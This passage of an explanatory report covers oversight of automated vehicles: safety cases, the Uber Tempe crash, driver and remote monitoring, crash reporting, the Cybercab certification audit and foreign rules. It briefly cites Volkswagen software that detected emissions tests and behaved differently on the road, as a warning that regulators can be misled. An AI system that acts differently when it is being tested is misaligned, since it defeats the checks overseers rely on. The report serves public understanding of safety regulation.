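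Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case." The standard does not prescribe any particular sensor or test. Most of its 281 pages list things a company might forget, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. A company may leave out items that don't matter for its vehicle. The list helps companies avoid overlooking hazards, but it doesn't show whether their evidence about each one is good enough.

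UL 4600 addresses vehicles with no human driver, so it would not have applied directly to Uber's tests. In 2019, Koopman and Beth Osyk described what a safety case for testing with a safety driver would need. The company would have to show that the driver is alert, responds in time and handles failures correctly, and that the software fails in ways a person can realistically supervise. Uber would have struggled with the last requirement even with a better driver, because its software gave no alert when it began to suppress braking.

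### The frameworks companies have published

Uber's self-driving unit published a Safety Case Framework on 16 July 2019 and let anyone reuse it. A framework sets out the claims a company intends to support, whereas a completed safety case also contains the evidence. Uber's top claim was that its "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Quartz's *Uber's launched its safety case for self-driving cars* describes the framework as a cross between a checklist and a decision tree, and quotes Noah Zych, the unit's chief of staff, calling it "imperfect".

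Kenner (2019), an Uber safety engineer, had presented the five principles behind it at a workshop three weeks earlier. Vehicles had to be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company had to be trustworthy. Aurora uses the same top claim and principles, and its definitions explain what they cover:

- Proficient means acceptably safe in normal operation. Predicting that Herzberg would cross belongs here.
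- Fail-safe means acceptably safe when something breaks.
- Continuously improving means that the company evaluates and corrects the safety problems it finds, such as drivers who use their phones.
- Resilient means acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. A safety driver watching television is a foreseeable misuse.
- Trustworthy applies to the company as a whole, including how it manages safety.

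If Uber had worked through these principles before March 2018, it would have had to consider nearly everything the NTSB later criticised, though it might still have reached the wrong conclusions.

In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, the online discussion that Jackson also joined, Thomas (2019) objected that Uber had published goals but avoided the hard questions of how safe is safe enough and what evidence would prove it. He wanted to see one difficult goal, such as cybersecurity, worked out in full. Kenner's presentation had itself listed "Defining How Safe is Safe" among the unsolved challenges. Martin (2019) thought Uber was on the right track but that the industry still had a long way to go. Both views are reasonable, since publishing the claims lets outsiders notice a missing one, but they can't judge the claims without evidence.

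Other companies' publications have the same limitation. Aurora has published only the top four levels of its framework, in a version last updated in January 2023. In spring 2025 it announced that it had completed the safety case for its driverless trucks in Texas, but outsiders cannot read the evidence. Waymo has published its method. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, explains how the company decides that a vehicle is safe enough to drive without a human driver. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) adds a procedure for judging whether the arguments and evidence are credible and whether staff have put them into practice properly. Waymo applies this procedure to its own work, and it has not published the complete case.

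Outsiders can therefore check Waymo's driving results, using crash reports and mileage, much better than they can check the company's reasons for expecting those results. This matters most just after a software update or a move to a new city, when there are few results to examine.

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. A full account of how a car responds to false lidar data would help an attacker, and test results may reveal trade secrets. But an assessor could review this material in confidence, and a company could still publish its assumptions and thresholds.

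### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should instead try to work out how the system could cause harm. Uber (2020) described its safety case as an argument that "convinces key stakeholders" that the risk is acceptable. This gives her view some support, because an argument can convince people and still be wrong.

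The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft type for the Ministry of Defence. In the official Nimrod Review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the type was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Their work had become a paperwork exercise, and it missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the plane.

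Uber could have made the same mistake with its 50,000 laps. A safety case written in February 2018 by people who believed the testing was going well might have cited the laps, the driver training and the phone ban, and concluded that one driver was enough. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

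One reply to Leveson is that an independent assessor can look for the weaknesses that the authors missed. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but the assessor may be a company employee. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. There is no public certificate, and he told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Outside firms can also fail, as Haddon-Cave found when he examined the Nimrod safety case. Its independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had not checked the work properly. An assessor needs the time, access and authority to reject a case, and should not depend on the company for future business.

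A second reply is to keep testing the argument after the vehicles are on the road. Edge Case Research (2020), a safety company where Koopman was technology chief, recommends doing this with safety performance indicators. Some measure whether the vehicle behaves safely, and others measure whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. The company sells help with safety cases, so it has an interest in the method. But the indicators answer Leveson's objection well, because the measurements can conflict with what the people who wrote the argument claimed.

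Uber could have tested its central assumption with little effort. A supervisor could have looked at ten still images from random moments in each driver's shift and investigated whenever two or more showed the driver looking down. This check would have flagged about 90% of shifts for a driver who looked down 34% of the time, as Vasquez did on the night of the crash. It would also have flagged about 9% of shifts for a driver who looked down 5% of the time, so supervisors would have had to watch some video before accusing anyone.

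The company also has to decide in advance what it will do when an indicator shows that an assumption is false. It might require a second person in every car until drivers' attention improves, or stop testing. If managers wait until then to decide, they will be under pressure to explain the result away and keep the cars running.

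## Who watches automated vehicles now: staff, companies and regulators

In 2018, no regulator was responsible for checking Uber's decision to rely on one safety driver. In Arizona, companies could test an automated vehicle with a person aboard without submitting an application. A 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, direct its movement if necessary. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, the governor added a requirement for vehicles with nobody aboard. Developers had to state in writing, within 60 days of starting, that these vehicles could reach a minimal risk condition and either met federal standards or had an exemption. The NTSB found that the state had no process for verifying these statements. Uber never had to submit one because its cars always carried a safety driver.

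Federal oversight was no stricter. NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but a test vehicle's software is part of the vehicle and also does some of the driving. NHTSA had no standard for automated driving systems and did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard when it switched off Volvo's braking system. The agency invited developers to publish a safety self-assessment on 12 topics, but did not evaluate the assessments. By November 2019 it had received 16, while 62 developers held permits to test in California. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures" (*Regulators, Mount Up*, The Truth About Cars, 2019).

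Other states did more to oversee testing. California had regulated it since 2014, and to get a permit, a company had to train its safety drivers and first test its vehicles in controlled conditions. Pennsylvania published guidance four months after the crash. Companies testing above 25 mph had to put a second person in the front seat or give a lone driver extra training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six developers in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before granting one.

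### The recommendations after Tempe

The NTSB (2019) made six recommendations. The table gives their status according to two NTSB web pages, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated in April 2026) and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
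| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how companies monitor safety drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crash risks and inattentive drivers | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | Closed December 2020 |
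| Uber | Finish its safety management system | Closed |

The NTSB says it closed the Uber recommendation in April 2024. That date is doubtful, because an interview Aurora published with Robert Sumwalt, who left as NTSB chairman in 2021, already describes the recommendation as closed with the rare rating "Exceeds Recommended Action".

NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March 2020 that it did not think mandatory reports would be appropriate "at this time". It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more consensus.

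The argument is partly convincing for perception, because there was no agreed test of whether software recognises pedestrians well enough, as the NTSB acknowledged. But NHTSA didn't need such a test to ask whether a company supervised its safety drivers. If a reviewer had asked Uber how often managers watched the videos, the company could not have answered.

### Watching from inside the car

Several groups now watch automated vehicles, at very different speeds.

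| Who or what watches | What they can detect | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | A dangerous manoeuvre or missed hazard | A second or two, if attentive |
| Camera that tracks the driver's gaze | Eyes off the road | A few seconds |
| Remote assistance | Problems that the car or a passenger reports | Seconds to minutes |
| Crash reports to NHTSA | Crashes that meet set criteria | Days |
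| Recalls | A defect in the whole fleet | Weeks or months |
| NTSB investigations | Causes, including poor management | A year or more |

A gaze camera films the driver's face, usually in infrared so that it works at night. Software locates the eyes, estimates where the person is looking and starts a timer when the gaze leaves the road. An alarm that times each glance separately can miss a driver who looks down often but briefly. Of Rafaela Vasquez's 23 glances in the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, 16 were shorter than three seconds, so a chime with a three-second delay would not have sounded for them. An alarm that sounds after a total of ten seconds of looking away in any half-minute would catch a driver who looks down a third of the time, however short the glances.

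In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require new cars with level 2 systems to have cameras that add up the driver's short glances away from the road. It also wants the cameras to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. These cameras can't tell whether a driver who is watching the road is ready to act. Lack of readiness was the problem in the test-track experiment, where 28% of drivers hit an object they were looking at. The recommendation doesn't cover test vehicles with automated driving systems, and the NTSB notes that there are still no federal requirements to manage the risks of testing them.

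Tesla used a different arrangement when it started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car, but had no steering wheel or brake pedal. Stopping the car might be enough when the software can't handle a situation at low speed, but it helps much less when the car needs to swerve or when stopping in traffic is dangerous. Tesla has since removed these employees from many of its cars.

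Tesla also tests versions of its two-seat Cybercab with a steering wheel and a supervising driver. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that these cars had four crashes in September 2026, one of them at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether the driver, the software or another road user was at fault. Driverless Cybercabs in Austin had four more crashes, all below 5 mph and without injuries. Crash rates can't be calculated from these counts without mileage figures.

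### Watching from a distance

Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and answered 98% of requests within three seconds.

These ratios mean little unless we know how often the cars ask for help, and none of the seven companies in Markey's survey would disclose that. A team that copes easily on a normal day can be too small when many cars ask at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

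Remote staff are also poor at catching mistakes that the car doesn't detect, because the car doesn't request help with them. Even when staff know about a problem, company rules may stop them from acting. Griffith reports that in January 2026 a man punched the windows of a Waymo car in San Francisco and threatened to kill the passengers. The passengers called Waymo, which said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The attack lasted about six minutes. The rule protects people outside the car, and it is hard to see how staff could safely override it over a video link, but it left the passengers trapped.

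### Crash reports, recalls and investigations

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. This is the biggest change from 2018. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It extended a one-day deadline to five days and dropped a separate ten-day report, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. Companies no longer have to file monthly reports or repeat a report that another company has filed, and a $1,000 threshold now applies to property damage, as FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) explains. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the amendment significantly eases some duties but leaves the basic structure intact.

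The order's omissions matter more than a delay of four days. It covers only crashes, so it would not have required Waymo to report cars that illegally passed school buses without hitting anyone, or cars that blocked junctions in San Francisco. The five-day reporting period also starts only when the company learns of the crash. That is a small problem for robotaxis, which stay in contact with their operators, but a larger one for privately owned cars. The NTSB found that Ford had no system for learning about reportable crashes involving its level 2 cars.

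Recalls cover the whole fleet, but they usually follow an incident on the road. In the school-bus case, Waymo corrected the last car eight weeks after the first known violation. NTSB investigations go deeper but take longer, and the agency can't order anyone to fix the problems it finds. Its Tempe report took 20 months. In April 2026 the agency was investigating two Waymo incidents from January, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026). In Austin a car passed a school bus that was loading children, and in Santa Monica a car struck a nine-year-old crossing the road near a school.

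### The Cybercab and the missing brake pedal

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards if it has doubts. Many of these standards assume a human driver. A company whose vehicle doesn't meet them can ask for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, took that route. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted it from parts of eight standards, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026). In return, Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles fully met the standards.

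Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, notes that Tesla instead certified the Cybercab itself. The car began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car.

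The brake standard is the hardest for Tesla to explain because it requires a foot control. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted a steering wheel and pedals for the certification tests and then removed them. Its order of 10 September contained 21 questions and required sworn answers by 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). The penalty for failing to answer properly is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million.

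Tesla met the deadline but asked NHTSA to keep its entire Cybercab safety response confidential. The public version contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that the only substantial public document is a 30-page guide for emergency workers. NHTSA's chief counsel can still require a fuller version. The agency has not found that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

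Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thinks the audit shows that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla" (Bode, 2026, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks the Cybercab could not comply with the standards under any reasonable reading (Outlook Business, *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*). Tesla's Lars Moravy has said the 2,500-vehicle limit would not apply to the car.

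The dispute may not last, because in June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The proposal is one of eight changes to the standards that NHTSA has begun, but the existing rules apply until those changes are finished (Abraham, 2026, *Tesla’s Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*).

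Whoever is right about the pedal, neither Tesla's certificate nor a list of exempted standards shows how well the software drives. No federal standard tests whether an automated driving system stops for a pedestrian.

### What Congress and the states may change

Federal law requires neither a safety case nor an independent audit, but that could change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal government was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would require companies to prepare a safety case. It would also raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and restrict states' power to set their own rules for how the systems perform. Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reports that there were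 still no clear national safety rules in late November.

California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public, and companies need further permission from the state's utilities commission to charge for rides. The state can restrict a permit when something goes wrong, as in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Police in California used to have no one to cite when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but since July 2026 they have been able to send the company a notice.

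Permits can create bad incentives. California made companies report how often a safety driver or the system itself switched off automated driving. The NTSB cites Phil Koopman and Beth Osyk's objection that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control.

### Approval before sale in other countries

In the European Union, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Two UN regulations extend this to software. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to show that it can detect, monitor and respond to cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life. Regulation 156 requires it to control software updates, protect them from tampering and work out whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If an update does, the manufacturer may need a new approval before releasing it. An outside assessor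 has to check the manufacturer's procedures. Both regulations have applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

The United States does not use these regulations. A similar rule would have required Waymo to consider whether its August 2025 release changed approved behaviour before the company sent the release to the fleet. Waymo might still have missed the school-bus fault. A good procedure makes such mistakes less likely, but an assessor who approves the procedure has not tested every update.

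| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | In force in the EU and other countries | Assessment of the company and approval of the vehicle type |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Not yet in force | Safety case, audit and tests |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; full use planned for late 2027 | Government authorisation |
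| China's standards on cybersecurity, updates and data recording | In force for new vehicle types since January 2026 | Testing and government approval |

An older UN regulation covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, a much narrower task than driving through a city without a driver. A UN working group approved a broader draft regulation in January 2026. It would require a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports once vehicles are in use. It could take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. The EU allows at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year, according to Soha.

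Britain's law requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the human average. The company is responsible for how the car drives, and withholding safety information from the government can be a crime. This offence is meant to deter conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging in San Francisco. The government is still preparing the detailed rules.

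China combines national standards with local permits that let a company move from testing to carrying passengers. Its industry ministry has been drafting a mandatory safety standard for level 3 and 4 systems. The permits did not prevent the Wuhan stoppage, and Beijing reportedly stopped issuing new ones afterward.

### Delay against self-certification

Developers and their supporters argue that every obstacle to automated vehicles leads to more deaths, because human drivers crash more. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames an industry that profits from injuries for holding back safer cars. Waymo's crash record supports the safety claim, at least for Waymo's own vehicles.

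Delaying a robotaxi launch can lead to more deaths or fewer, depending on how safe the vehicles are. Suppose a company wants to run 4,000 robotaxis that together drive 240 million miles a year. At the human rate in the insurers' study, people would have about five fatal crashes over that distance. If the robotaxis halve that rate, a six-month delay leads to one or two fatal crashes that they would have avoided. If they double it, the same delay prevents two or three. The argument against delay therefore depends on already knowing that the system is safer, and a company with a new vehicle usually can't know that. The effect also grows with the fleet, so a six-month delay would make almost no difference for 40 cars but could lead to more than a hundred additional deaths for 400,000 cars already proven safer.

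Critics reply that self-certification repeats the conditions of 2018, when Uber judged its own tests and nobody outside the company examined its reasoning. Jennifer Homendy, then an NTSB board member, complained that federal guidance used "should" and "encourage" where it needed "shall", according to The Nation Thailand. The comparison is partly unfair, because companies must now report serious crashes within days, and NHTSA began its audit of the Cybercab on the first day of service. American carmakers have also certified their own cars for decades, but they certify an ordinary car's brakes against a published test with a pass mark. No such test exists for the software that decides when to brake, so the critics are right that little has changed in this respect since Tempe.

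Prior approval can fail as well. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed European approval with software that detected the emissions test and behaved differently on the road. An authority that reads a safety case only before launch could be misled in the same way, so it would still need crash data and the power to restrict a fleet later.

The two sides disagree less about small fleets than about large ones, because an early review delays few cars. A bill before the council in Washington, D.C., takes this approach. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026) reports that companies would start with safety-driver tests, then move to driverless tests and then to limited passenger service, with no more than 800 vehicles in the city across all operators.
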